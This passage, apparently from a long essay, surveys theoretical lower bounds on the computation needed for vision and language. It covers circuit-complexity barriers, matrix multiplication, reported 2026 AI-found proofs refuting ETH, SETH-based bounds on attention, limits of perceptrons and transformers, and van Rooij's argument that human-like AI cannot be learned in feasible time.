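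It is less clear what natural proofs can do at the scale of a photograph. ResNet-152's 3 × 10^14 gates are about n^2.4 for a picture of n = 1.2 million bits, and the original barrier concerns bounds above every fixed power of n. Whether it also blocks a bound of n^2.4 depends on how small the circuits for pseudorandom functions can be, and they may be very small. Loff and colleagues cite a recent result by Ran Raz that, under strong but reasonable cryptographic assumptions, natural proofs cannot even show that circuits computing linear functions need more than n times every fixed power of log n.

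### A barrier that needs no assumption

Loff and colleagues prove a version of the barrier without a cryptographic assumption, but only for shallow circuits and for natural proofs whose test is also a shallow circuit of reasonable size. Most known lower-bound proofs for shallow circuits, including those based on the Switching Lemma, are of this kind.

For circuits with d layers, the Switching Lemma shows that parity needs about 2^(n^(1/(d−1))) gates, ignoring a constant factor in the exponent. Loff and colleagues prove that when d is at least 7, no proof of the restricted kind, such as the lemma's own, can establish a bound above 2^(n^(7/(d−5))) for any function. To prove this, they construct pseudorandom functions that circuits with d layers can compute but no shallow test can recognise, and they use a version of the Switching Lemma to show that the tests fail.

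The barrier is still far above any bound that anyone has proved. For a circuit with 20 layers and the photograph's 1.2 million input bits, the Switching Lemma gives a bound of about four gates (2^2.1) if we take the constant to be 1. The barrier starts at about 2^690 gates. A useful bound for shallow circuits could lie anywhere between the two without contradicting the theorem.

Shallow AND/OR circuits are also a poor model of real neural networks, because networks add up long lists of numbers and these circuits need very many gates to compute even parity. A shallow circuit whose gates can count how many of their inputs are ones is a closer match. Theorists believe such circuits can compute secure pseudorandom functions, so Loff and colleagues do not expect natural proofs to give strong lower bounds for them.

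### How far gate elimination can go

*Convergent Gate Elimination* describes functions that other researchers built to resist gate elimination. For these functions, any single substitution reduces the size of the smallest circuit by at most a constant. Existing arguments make only a small, fixed number of substitutions at each step, so they cannot prove a bound for these functions that grows faster than a constant times n. The method may still prove stronger bounds for other functions, since nobody has proved a general barrier.

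Carmosino, Dang and Jackman (2025), in *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME*, judge it unlikely that gate elimination can prove bounds above 11n for wide classes of functions. This likely limit most directly explains why the bounds for general circuits are weak, since all the record bounds come from gate elimination. For the photograph, 11n is 13.2 million gates, more than 20 million times fewer than for ResNet-152.

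### Finding the smallest circuit

The minimum circuit size problem (MCSP) is to find the smallest number of gates that can compute a function, given the function's full table of answers. For a function of n input bits, the table has 2^n bits.

Carmosino and colleagues report that, after nearly fifty years, nobody knows whether MCSP is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as 3-SAT. But if cryptography works, MCSP has no fast algorithm. Loff and colleagues point out that "has no small circuit" is a useful and large property in Razborov and Rudich's sense. A fast algorithm for MCSP would also make this property constructive, and would break every pseudorandom function.

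A variant of the problem is closer to vision because its table has blanks where any answer will do, just as no answer is wrong for a picture of pure noise. Shuichi Hirahara proved that this variant is NP-hard, provided the translation from other problems may use random choices. But this hardness applies to a method that must work for every table. A special argument may still establish the minimum for one particular function, as it did for parity. Of six explicit functions or families for which Carmosino and colleagues list the best known bounds on AND/OR circuits with free inverters, only parity has a known exact minimum. For the multiplexer, which outputs the input bit at a given address, the minimum is at least 2(n − 1) and at most 2n plus a multiple of √n.

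Proving a minimum for a single case can take much longer than finding the best answer. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes how Keld Helsgaun found a route of 855,597 units through 24,978 places in Sweden in March 2003. By June, researchers had proved that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units. They finished proving that Helsgaun's route was the shortest in May 2004, after the equivalent of about 85 years of work on one computer. The lower bound was within a hundredth of one percent of the answer after three months, whereas for ResNet-152 the two differ by a factor of tens of millions.

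### Multiplying 3-by-3 matrices

Matrix multiplication shows how hard it is to find a minimum even for a tiny task with an exact definition. The school method for multiplying two 3-by-3 matrices uses 27 multiplications. Julian Laderman found a method with 23 in 1976, and Markus Bläser proved in 2003 that at least 19 are necessary. For more than two decades afterwards, nobody closed the gap. (These counts treat additions as free and do not let a method swap the order of factors.)

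An exhaustive search is infeasible even in the simplest arithmetic, where every number is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. Each multiplication multiplies a sum of entries from one matrix by a sum of entries from the other. Each matrix has nine entries, which gives 511 possible sums per matrix and 261,121 possible products. To rule out a method with 22 multiplications, the search would have to check about 10^98 sets of products. Symmetries reduce that number, but not nearly enough to make the search feasible.

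The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the smallest power of n that describes how the number of operations grows when multiplying large n × n matrices. The school method gives an exponent of 3 and Strassen's gives about 2.81, and by 2024 the best known value was about 2.371. ω cannot be less than 2 because the answer has n² entries. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) describes an exponent of 2 as the goal mathematicians were working towards.

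OpenAI now claims that the goal is impossible. A manuscript it published on 2 October 2026 lowered the exponent to 2.25, according to Xataka, and on 24 November OpenAI claimed a matching lower bound. The argument, as *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* outlines it, concerns a different task: checking that none of several separate lists contains a repeated entry. If matrices could be multiplied with a smaller exponent, the circuits for this check could be smaller than the minimum size mathematicians had already proved.

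The new theorem does not help with 3-by-3 matrices, because its bound of n^(9/4)/2 comes to 6 multiplications for n = 3, well below Bläser's bound of 19. For matrices smaller than 16 by 16, the new bound is even lower than the number of entries in the answer. Similarly, thezvi reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that nobody has yet found a case where the October method is faster in practice.

### The other algebraic claims of November 2026

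The proofs of VP ≠ VNP that OpenAI and Anthropic published on 23 November concern the permanent, which looks almost the same as the determinant but is much harder to compute. For a 2-by-2 matrix with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 13-by-13 matrix, each has more than six billion terms, as NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* notes. Yet Gaussian elimination, the standard school method for solving systems of equations, finds the determinant with fewer than a thousand multiplications and divisions. The best-known shortcut for the permanent, a formula Herbert Ryser published in 1963, takes about 100,000 multiplications.

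*Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* (2026), written in October, reports that theorists had proved that the permanent has no polynomial-size circuits with a fixed number of layers. The November proofs remove the limit on layers. According to kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи*, Anthropic's version also covers circuits that only approximate the polynomial. These circuits approximate it algebraically, as a formula, which is different from computing roughly the right number for most matrices.

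Anthropic's Lean proof has about 73,000 lines. Lean confirms that the formal theorem follows from its assumptions, but people still have to check that this theorem matches the one in the paper, as Anthropic's documentation notes. Eurasia Review adds that the Lean check of the separation may not cover every numerical bound in the papers. РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* reports that the companies' proofs take different approaches and that Tom Gur of Cambridge called the progress unprecedented. Because two different proofs have been machine-checked, the main result is very likely right, but the numerical bounds deserve more caution until specialists have read them.

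Varun Kanade of Oxford told the same outlet that the results may bring a solution to P versus NP closer, though probably only with new methods. Eurasia Review uses the Swedish map to explain why the separation does not settle that question. Each road gets its own algebraic symbol. Multiplying the symbols along each complete tour and adding up the products for all possible tours gives a polynomial. The separation implies that computing this polynomial takes enormous circuits, but a dispatcher needs only one short tour, and finding one does not require the polynomial.

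OpenAI also claims to have improved on the fast Fourier transform, the standard method for splitting a signal into its frequencies. Root.cz reports that the number of operations now grows as about n√(log n) instead of n log n, and that the result includes a matching lower bound. For about a million samples, the new algorithm would reduce the number of operations from 21 million to 4.7 million if the constants were equal. The main claims have Lean versions, but nobody has yet shown a practical gain. The lower bound applies to linear circuits, whose gates only add inputs and multiply them by fixed numbers, so it does not rule out a faster method of another kind.

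If both OpenAI claims hold up, the best guesses about these minima were wrong in opposite directions. The lowest possible exponent for matrix multiplication would be 2.25, higher than the two that many mathematicians hoped for. The fast Fourier transform would not be optimal, despite more than sixty years as the best known method. How long a method has lasted would therefore be weak evidence that it is close to the minimum.

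### Exact algebra and trained networks

These results would show that strong lower bounds can be proved for exact algebraic problems. Loff and colleagues had already noted that the natural-proofs barrier is less certain for algebraic circuits than for Boolean ones. But no one knows how to turn such bounds into a minimum amount of computation for vision or language.

One reason is that the matrix theorem counts only multiplications and divisions, and leaves out those by a constant. In a trained image network, the weights are constants, and nearly all the work consists of multiplying them by values computed from the picture, so the theorem counts almost none of ResNet-152's 10^10 FLOP. The transformer, the network design behind most language models, also multiplies pairs of matrices that both depend on the text. The theorem could apply to those steps if the results had to be exact and the matrices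 could be arbitrary.

A neural network's matrix multiplications don't have to be exact. For example, a layer might multiply a list of 4,096 numbers by a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix of weights, which takes 16.8 million multiplications. If the product of a 4,096-by-64 matrix and a 64-by-4,096 matrix approximates the weights well enough, the layer can multiply by those two smaller matrices in turn, which takes 524,288 multiplications, 32 times fewer. We have to test by experiment whether the network still recognises dogs after this change, because we can't work that out from a theorem about exact matrix multiplication.

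## Bounds that rest on a conjecture or on one kind of machine

Because unconditional proofs yield so little, complexity theorists often assume that one well-studied problem is hard and work out which other problems must then be hard too. The resulting lower bounds are conditional, meaning they hold only if the assumption is true. In 2023 and 2024, this method produced the results that came closest to a minimum for language processing, but the assumption behind them is now almost certainly false.

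### Two conjectures about satisfiability

Trying every choice of true and false for 100 variables takes 2^100 trials, or about 10^30. Faster methods exist for 3-SAT. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes one that Monien and Speckenmeyer published in 1985, whose running time grows as about 1.618^n for n variables. For 100 variables, that is about 8 × 10^20. Later methods lowered the base further, but each extra variable still multiplied the running time by a fixed factor.

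The exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, is the conjecture that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest formulas with n variables. The strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) concerns k-SAT, where a clause may contain up to k variables. It is the conjecture that for every ε above zero there is a k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)n) steps. If SETH is true, exhaustive search becomes nearly unbeatable as clauses get longer.

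Most bounds derived from SETH pass through a simpler problem called orthogonal vectors. Given two lists of N strings of zeros and ones, all of the same length, the task is to decide whether some string in the first list and some string in the second have no position where both contain a 1. Checking every pair takes N² comparisons. The orthogonal vectors conjecture is that no algorithm can solve the problem in N^(2−ε) steps, for any fixed ε above zero, even if the strings are only some constant times log N long.

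SETH implies this conjecture, as we can see from a formula with 40 variables. If we split the variables into two groups of 20, each group has 2^20, or about a million, possible settings. For each setting, we write a string with one position per clause, putting a 0 where the setting satisfies the clause and a 1 where it does not. If a string from the first group and a string from the second have no 1 in common, at least one of the two settings satisfies each clause, so together they satisfy the formula.

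Comparing all pairs takes 2^40 comparisons, which is no better than trying every assignment. But an algorithm that needed only N^1.9 steps would take 2^38 steps, or 2^(0.95n) for n variables. If it worked for clauses of any length, it would refute SETH.

### From satisfiability to attention

Attention is the step in which a transformer compares every token with every other. For each token the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The score of a pair is the inner product of one token's query and the other's key, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. The output for a token is an average of all the values, in which each value is weighted by e raised to the power of its score. A text of 100,000 tokens has 10^10 pairs. (Most language models compare a token only with earlier ones, which halves the number.)

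In *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (2023), Josh Alman and Zhao Song asked whether an algorithm could get these outputs without going through all the pairs. They considered n tokens, with queries and keys of a length proportional to log n, and allowed a small error in the output. If the entries of the queries and keys grow more slowly than √(log n), an algorithm can do this in barely more than n steps. If the entries may be as large as some constant times √(log n), SETH implies that no algorithm can do it in n^(2−ε) steps. The difficulty comes from large entries, which let a few tokens dominate the average.

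Huang and Chen (2026), in *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension*, give a reduction that makes the connection with orthogonal vectors easy to see. It uses attention to find, for each vector in one list, its largest inner product with any vector in another. The queries are the vectors in the first list multiplied by a large number β, and the second list serves as both the keys and the values. The output for a query is a weighted average of the second list, so its inner product with the original vector is a weighted average of all the inner products. The weights grow exponentially with the inner product, so the largest inner products dominate the average. The average falls short of the maximum by at most (ln n)/β, so a β of 4 ln n brings it within a quarter. If all the entries are whole numbers, rounding gives the exact maximum.

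This method can find orthogonal vectors if every vector in the first list is negated. The largest inner product for a vector is then 0 if it has an orthogonal partner, and −1 or less if it has none. With a million vectors in each list, β is about 55, and a single attention step over a million keys is enough to determine whether the formula with 40 variables has a solution, so a fast algorithm for attention would also give a fast one for satisfiability. Alman and Song needed a more careful reduction to make this work with much smaller entries.

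The length of the queries and keys matters too. For any fixed length d, Huang and Chen give an algorithm that takes fewer than n² steps. Its running time is nearly proportional to n when d is 2 or 3, and grows as about n^(4/3) when d is 4 or 5. But when d is 128, a common size in language models, it grows as about n^1.97. With a million tokens, that is about a third fewer steps than n² if we ignore constants and logarithmic factors, but these would probably cancel the saving.

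### The most similar pair of documents

A bound on computing attention leaves open whether language processing needs attention. Several groups have built language models without it, such as Mamba, which keeps a running summary of the text and does work proportional to the text's length. Alman and Hantao Yu, in *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (2024), therefore proved a bound for a task instead. The task is to find the most similar pair among n documents, each represented by how often each word occurs in it. A transformer can do this with its ordinary quadratic attention. Under SETH, any method needs roughly n² steps, so a model that runs in n^1.9 steps could not do the task for large n.

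The connection with orthogonal vectors is simplest for the *least* similar pair. Each string becomes a document that contains the word for a position if the string has a 1 there. The documents from the first list all get the same extra word, and those from the second list all get another, so two documents from the same list always share a word. Then two documents have no word in common exactly when they come from an orthogonal pair. Proving the bound for the most similar pair is harder, because two documents from the same list may happen to be almost identical.

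This comes closer to a minimum for a language task than anything from circuit complexity, but it is still of little use as a floor for human-level performance. A set of 1,000 documents has 499,500 pairs. A person comparing them at one second per pair would need 139 hours, so people don't meet the standard either. The computation is also small. If each comparison takes 1,000 FLOP, the total is 5 × 10^8 FLOP, a quarter of what a language model with a billion parameters uses for one token. The theorem itself gives no number for 1,000 documents, because it only sets a lower bound on how fast the work grows as documents are added.

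### October 2026

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that ETH is false. According to the Spanish-language technology site Enter, the company says that its model found the proof on 16 October and that Lean checked it the next day. The proof gives an algorithm that counts the satisfying assignments of a k-SAT formula with n variables, for any fixed k, in about 2^(C·n·log log n/√(log n)) steps, where C is a constant that depends on k. Since √(log n) eventually outgrows any multiple of log log n, the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n. Under ETH, it would have to stay above some fixed fraction.

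Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain the main idea with three switches and two rules, "switch 1 or switch 2 is on" and "switch 2 or switch 3 is on". For each of the eight settings of the three switches, a rule scores 1 if the setting obeys it and 0 if not, and the two scores are multiplied. The eight products add up to 5, the number of settings that obey both rules. Because both rules involve switch 2, you cannot count the settings for each rule separately and multiply the counts.

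Now replace switch 2 in the second rule with a blend, (1 − T) times switch 2 plus T times switch 3. The sum becomes 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second rule mentions only switch 3, and the problem splits in two. Switches 1 and 2 have three good settings and switch 3 has one, so the sum is 3 × 1 = 3. The line has a slope of −2 there, and following it back to T = 0 gives 5, the answer to the original problem. For a large formula the line becomes a curve, so the algorithm needs several values of T and more than just the slope at each. The formula also never splits completely, and the algorithm has to go through every possible value of some summaries that still connect the parts. OpenAI's proof balances these costs so that the total stays well below 2^n for large enough n. (The company's best bound comes from another method, in an appendix.)

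How large n must be depends on C, which OpenAI's paper does not give. For 100 variables, the formula above, with natural logarithms, reduces the exponent from 100 to 71 if C is 1. If C is 2, it raises the exponent to 142, which is worse than trying every assignment. Dias and Lima calculate that the bound beats exhaustive search only above about 10^32 variables with C = 2, and only above 10^126 with C = 3. They also traced the constants through the appendix and found that, for formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable, the proof guarantees no saving until the number of variables and clauses, written in binary, has more than a billion digits. The algorithm could still be faster than the proof guarantees, but neither the refutation nor the bounds it undermines give a useful number for a problem of realistic size.

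Anthropic published a paper with another proof soon after OpenAI's announcement. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker running time than OpenAI's paper does. That running time still refutes ETH. Fortnow recommends starting with an exposition by Ryan O'Donnell of Carnegie Mellon, who gave up the best running time to get a simpler proof. Shiva Kintali did the same. According to Eurasia Review, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass gave another argument against ETH on 25 November.

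Impagliazzo and Paturi are organizing an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT, a longtime sceptic about ETH. The three wrote that their participation should not count as certification, and they asked OpenAI for all its raw data. According to Enter, the company agreed to publish it. UC San Diego described the review on 19 November, and Eurasia Review's early December account mentions no verdict. Fortnow had not checked the proof but thought it safe to assume that ETH is "toast". Given a Lean proof and several simpler versions by people outside the companies, it would be very surprising if the review found otherwise.

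SETH implies ETH, so SETH is false as well. Alman and Song's bound and Alman and Yu's bound were both derived from SETH, so they rest on a false premise.

### Whether orthogonal vectors can carry the bounds

The orthogonal vectors conjecture follows from SETH but does not imply it, so it may be true even though SETH is false. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* reports that the conjecture remains open and that nobody knows how to use the new k-SAT algorithms to get a much faster algorithm for orthogonal vectors.

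Trying to translate the problem back into satisfiability shows the obstacle. It takes log N bits to name one string in a list of N, so 2 log N variables can name a pair. For each position, the formula has to state that the two named strings do not both have a 1 there. Whether they do can depend on all 2 log N variables, a number that grows with N, but OpenAI's guarantee covers only clauses of a fixed length. Breaking the long conditions into short clauses requires extra variables, and if there are about N of them, the new algorithm is far slower than comparing every pair.

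The bounds for language tasks can therefore rest directly on the orthogonal vectors conjecture. *Faster Algorithms for Average-Case Orthogonal Vectors and Closest Pair Problems* (2024) notes that most SETH-hardness results start from the orthogonal vectors problem. For attention, Huang and Chen's reduction gives a roughly quadratic lower bound from the conjecture without assuming SETH, as long as the dimension of the queries and keys grows with n, however slowly. Alman and Yu's argument also uses the orthogonal vectors problem.

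There is some new evidence for the conjecture that doesn't depend on SETH. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* proves, with no assumption, that circuits with any fixed number of layers of AND and OR gates need at least N^(2−ε) gates for large N, if the strings are as long as a suitable fixed power of log N. This rules out shortcuts only for shallow circuits, which are inefficient even at computing parity. Other researchers have proposed replacements for SETH. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) derives the hardness of orthogonal vectors from a hypothesis about a special family of formulas whose clauses get longer as the number of variables grows.

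*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) mentions a further hypothesis that the refutation does not affect: exhaustive search is nearly optimal for formulas whose clauses can have any length. The argument that splits the variables into two groups does not depend on clause length, so this hypothesis also rules out fast algorithms for orthogonal vectors, at least when the strings can be long.

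However, a related conjecture was refuted in the same month. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether three of n whole numbers add up to zero, and theorists had conjectured that it takes about n² steps. *Exhaustive Search* reports that Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams announced an algorithm that takes about n^1.9992. Ignoring constants, it would save about 2% of the steps for a hundred billion numbers, but that is enough to refute the conjecture. The orthogonal vectors conjecture has lost its main theoretical support, and one of the conjectures most closely related to it has been refuted, so a bound that depends on orthogonal vectors is less secure than it seemed in 2024.

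Brunner and colleagues propose returning to a weaker conjecture from 1990, the satisfiability hypothesis. It rules out algorithms that take 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps for a formula of length L, and the new algorithms are too slow to contradict it. They show that many bounds derived from ETH still hold under this hypothesis, with slightly smaller exponents. It cannot support the bounds on attention and documents, though, because an algorithm for orthogonal vectors that took N^1.9 steps would solve satisfiability in 2^(0.95n) steps, which the hypothesis allows.

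Losing the support for a bound does not by itself produce a faster algorithm. Fortnow points out that the best known methods for the travelling salesman problem still take about 2^n steps for n cities, because translating the problem into 3-SAT produces too many variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes the same obstacle for problems where the solution must be a connected part of a network. The natural translation needs about n log n variables for a network of n points, and dividing that by √(log n) still leaves more than n in the exponent. Similarly, whether or not the quadratic bound on attention is true, the refutation of SETH has not made attention any faster to compute exactly.

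### Perceptrons and connected figures

Another way to get a strong bound is to restrict the machine. The classic example is the perceptron, an early kind of neural network that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied in *Perceptrons* (1969). Their perceptron takes a black-and-white picture as input and applies many detectors to it. Each detector depends on at most k pixels and outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no. The perceptron multiplies each output by a weight, adds the results, and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. It can have any number of detectors and any weights, and k is called its order.

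Minsky and Papert proved that no fixed order is enough to decide, for pictures of every size, whether the black pixels form a single connected figure. Their argument uses a picture with m + 1 solid black rows, separated by m rows in which each pixel can be black or white. The figure is connected exactly when each of those m rows has at least one black pixel, which joins the solid rows above and below it.

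Suppose a perceptron of order k gets all such pictures right. The answer depends only on the numbers of black pixels in the m rows, x₁ to x_m, so we can average the perceptron's total over all pictures with the same numbers. The average is a polynomial in x₁ to x_m of degree at most k, and it still exceeds the threshold exactly when all the numbers are positive. Now let x₁ = (t − 1)², x₂ = (t − 3)², and so on up to x_m = (t − (2m − 1))². The average becomes a polynomial in t of degree at most 2k. When t is 1, 3, …, 2m − 1, one row is empty, so the polynomial is at or below the threshold. When t is 0, 2, …, 2m, no row is empty, so it is above the threshold. It therefore crosses the threshold at least 2m times, so its degree is at least 2m. Since the degree is also at most 2k, k is at least m.

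At most 4m² pixels per row are enough to fit these numbers. For m = 10, the picture has 21 rows of 400 pixels, and some detectors must each take input from at least 10 pixels, a minimum that rises as the picture grows.

This impossibility proof for a visual task depends on no conjecture, but an ordinary program decides connectedness easily. It starts at any black pixel, marks it, and keeps marking black neighbours of marked pixels until none are left. The figure is connected if no black pixel remains unmarked. For the picture with 8,400 pixels this takes tens of thousands of steps. The theorem shows that a perceptron cannot decide connectedness by a single weighted vote over small local features, and it doesn't apply to a program that stores which pixels it has visited.

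### Transformers with a fixed number of layers

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a similar limit for transformers in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023). A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers. If its numbers have on the order of log n bits for an input of n tokens, a circuit can do the same work with a fixed number of layers, gates that can count how many of their inputs are ones, and a size that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. TC0 is the class of problems that such circuits can solve, so such a transformer cannot solve any problem outside TC0 if it answers immediately.

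Keeping track of five shuffled cups is probably such a problem. The input is a list of shuffles, and the task is to work out where the cups end up. David Barrington's work from the 1980s implies that this task is as hard as any in a class called NC1, which contains TC0. Most theorists believe that NC1 is larger than TC0, in which case no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do the task for lists of every length. Nobody has proved that NC1 is larger, so this bound depends on a conjecture, and it applies only to transformers of that design.

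A program can do the task with five variables that it updates after each shuffle, so a million shuffles take about five million moves. The network has difficulty because it must finish in a fixed number of rounds. But this restriction may not matter for any list a person would ever see. Each round of combining neighbouring shuffles in pairs halves the length of the list, so if each layer could do one round, 32 layers would be enough for four billion shuffles.

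A transformer can also avoid the restriction by writing out intermediate steps. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next pass through the layers, so a network with 32 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can apply up to 32,000 layers in sequence. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2024) shows that a number of steps proportional to the length of the input is enough for tasks like the cups. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P.

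### Counting reasoning tokens

Each token a network writes requires another pass through it, so a minimum number of reasoning tokens is also a minimum amount of computation for that network. *Lost in Transmission* (2025), by Tobias Schnabel, Kiran Tomlinson and colleagues, provides a basis for such minimums with a simplified model of a transformer, the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO). Wherever the input is split in two, a BAPO must work out the answer from the second part, a summary of the first part that is only a few bits long, and a few tokens it selects from the first part. The summary must be computed without access to the second part. A problem is BAPO-hard if no fixed number of bits and tokens is enough for inputs of every length.

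Deciding whether most bits in a string are ones is BAPO-hard. If we cut a 1,000-bit string in the middle, the first half can contain anywhere from 0 to 500 ones, and depending on the second half, a difference of one in that count can change the answer. A summary of the first half therefore needs 9 bits to distinguish the 501 possibilities, and more for longer strings. Picking out a few individual bits of the first half hardly helps. Schnabel and colleagues found that GPT-4o and models from the Claude and Gemini families did well on BAPO-easy problems and failed on fairly small BAPO-hard ones. They also proved that writing out steps can turn any BAPO-hard problem into a series of easy ones.

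*Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), by the same group, proves that the number of reasoning tokens must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input for three BAPO-hard problems, including the majority question and deciding whether two points in a network are connected. It also gives methods that come close to this minimum. In experiments with reasoning models, the number of tokens grew roughly in proportion to the input, and the models failed when limited to far fewer. The theorem therefore seems to apply to current systems, even though BAPO is a simplification.

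*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proved bounds for transformers in which each attention unit picks out a single token. For parity, it also found that the number of steps must grow roughly in proportion to the number of bits. The minimum circuit size for parity is known exactly, which allows an unusually direct comparison. Suppose a transformer with a billion parameters needs one reasoning token per bit. For 1,000 bits, writing the tokens takes 2 × 10^12 FLOP, or about 6 × 10^16 gates at 64-bit precision. The smallest circuit for the task has 999 gates. A language model that can run programs avoids most of the transformer's computation by writing one line of code to count the ones.

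## Arguments that human-like thinking is provably intractable

Some researchers have applied complexity theory to vision, reasoning and the building of human-like machines. Their boldest claim is that building human-like AI is intractable, meaning that the work required grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. The mathematics behind these claims is mostly sound, but it applies to problems far more general than the ones people solve.

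### Searching a picture without using the target

In *The Complexity of Perceptual Search Tasks* (1989), the vision scientist John Tsotsos asked how hard it is to find something in a picture. He distinguished task-directed search, which uses knowledge of the target, from bottom-up search, which does not.

The formal version of bottom-up search, visual match, takes a test image, a goal image and two thresholds. Each pixel has a difference, which measures how far the two images disagree there, and a correlation, which is high where both images are bright. The question is whether some set of pixels has a total difference no greater than the first threshold and a total correlation no less than the second. Checking one set is quick, but an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 2^50,176 sets.

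Tsotsos proved that visual match is NP-complete. Ronald Rensink's *A New Proof of the NP-Completeness of Visual Match* (1989) gives a simpler argument based on the knapsack problem. In that problem, each item has a weight and a value, and you must decide whether some of the items are together worth at least a certain amount without exceeding a weight limit. The proof turns each item into a place in a picture, with the item's value as the correlation there and its weight as the difference. A set of places that matches well enough then corresponds to a selection of items that meets both conditions. A fast method for visual match would therefore also quickly solve the knapsack problem, which is NP-complete.

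If knowledge of the target guides the search, the work grows only in proportion to the number of items on display. No purely bottom-up method can handle vision in full generality, Tsotsos concluded, and since people routinely find objects in cluttered scenes, a real visual system must give up some of that generality. *Analyzing vision at the complexity level* (Tsotsos, 1990) argued that approximation and a good allocation of the brain's resources make visual search tractable. For example, a system that considers only rectangular regions has about 635 million to check in a 224-by-224 picture, few enough for a computer to check one by one, though rectangles fit some objects, such as bicycles, poorly.

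Even the general problem may be easier than it looks. *Unbounded visual search is not both biologically plausible and NP-Complete* (Kube, 1991) disputes the result. One good reason to agree is that the knapsack problem is hard only if the weights and values can have many digits. If each pixel's brightness is a whole number from 0 to 255, the differences in a 224-by-224 picture add up to at most 12.8 million. A program can go through the pixels one at a time and record, for each possible total difference, the highest total correlation so far. That takes about 6 × 10^11 steps, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes. So visual match is NP-complete only if the number of digits per pixel can keep growing with the size of the picture, which isn't the case for eyes or cameras.

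### Using hardness to reject theories of the mind

In 2008, Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, defended a general version of this reasoning, the tractable cognition thesis. The thesis holds that the functions minds compute must be tractable, because people think with limited brains in limited time. A theory is therefore wrong if it implies that people solve an NP-hard problem exactly for every input.

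The philosopher Paul Thagard developed a theory that people decide what to believe by looking for coherence. In this theory, people divide their beliefs into accepted and rejected ones to satisfy as many constraints as possible. Some constraints link beliefs that support each other, such as "it rained" and "the ground is wet", and others link beliefs that conflict. With 60 beliefs there are 2^60 possible divisions, or about 10^18, and finding the best one is NP-hard in general.

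A theorist who accepts the thesis has to revise the theory, for example by assuming that only a few pairs of beliefs ever conflict. Five conflicting pairs involve at most ten beliefs. A program can try all 1,024 ways of accepting or rejecting those ten, and for each one a standard fast algorithm finds the best division of the rest. The revised theory also predicts that people should struggle when many of their beliefs conflict. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) recommends this approach of looking for the smallest revision that makes a theory tractable, and questioning the theory's starting point if there isn't one.

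Hardness used this way cannot provide a minimum computation for human-level performance, because the thesis assumes that people achieve their performance with modest resources, and a machine only has to match that performance.

### A proof about learning to behave like a person

In the same 2024 paper, van Rooij and her co-authors also claim to prove that nobody can create a human-like system by machine learning in a feasible amount of time.

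The argument concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under better conditions than any real engineer. Ingenia can draw error-free examples, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it, both encoded as bit strings. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented, but must produce a program no longer than some limit K.

The standard for success is very low. In each situation some behaviours are human-like, and the program has to pick one of those more often than random guessing would, by a margin of at least 1/n^d, where n is the length of the situations in bits and d is any fixed number. Suppose one behaviour in a thousand is human-like, situations are 1,000 bits long and d = 1. Guessing then succeeds 0.1% of the time, and a program that succeeds 0.2% of the time passes. Ingenia only needs a similarly small chance of finding such a program.

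Van Rooij and colleagues allow every candidate program to be fast to run, so that their result would hold even if all human thinking is tractable. The theorem is therefore about the computation needed to find a human-like program, and even a flawless proof would not give a lower bound on the computation needed to run one.

The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. You can draw examples that each consist of n bits and a label, 0 or 1. You know that either some efficient program of at most k bits always predicts the label, or no program of that size predicts it appreciably better than a coin toss, and you have to decide which is true. Hirahara proved that this is NP-hard, despite the wide gap between the two cases. The same work contains his result on the minimum circuit size problem with blanks in the table.

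Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. To solve a case of Perfect-vs-Chance, we treat the n bits as a situation and the label as the behaviour, and set K equal to k. We run the method several times and test each resulting program on fresh examples. The method should eventually find a program that beats chance if a perfect program exists, and it cannot find one if no program beats chance. Testing a program takes little computation. For example, 40,000 examples are enough to detect a program that is right 51% of the time, because random guessing would almost never score that far from 50% on so many. A fast learning method would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for an NP-hard problem, and most theorists believe that no such algorithm exists.

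Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that looks human-like in casual tests but differs from people in an enormous number of situations. They expect scaling up to realistic situations to consume astronomical resources. They also argue that building a mind piece by piece would not help, because if engineers could quickly learn the pieces and put them together, they could quickly learn the whole.

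### The source of the examples

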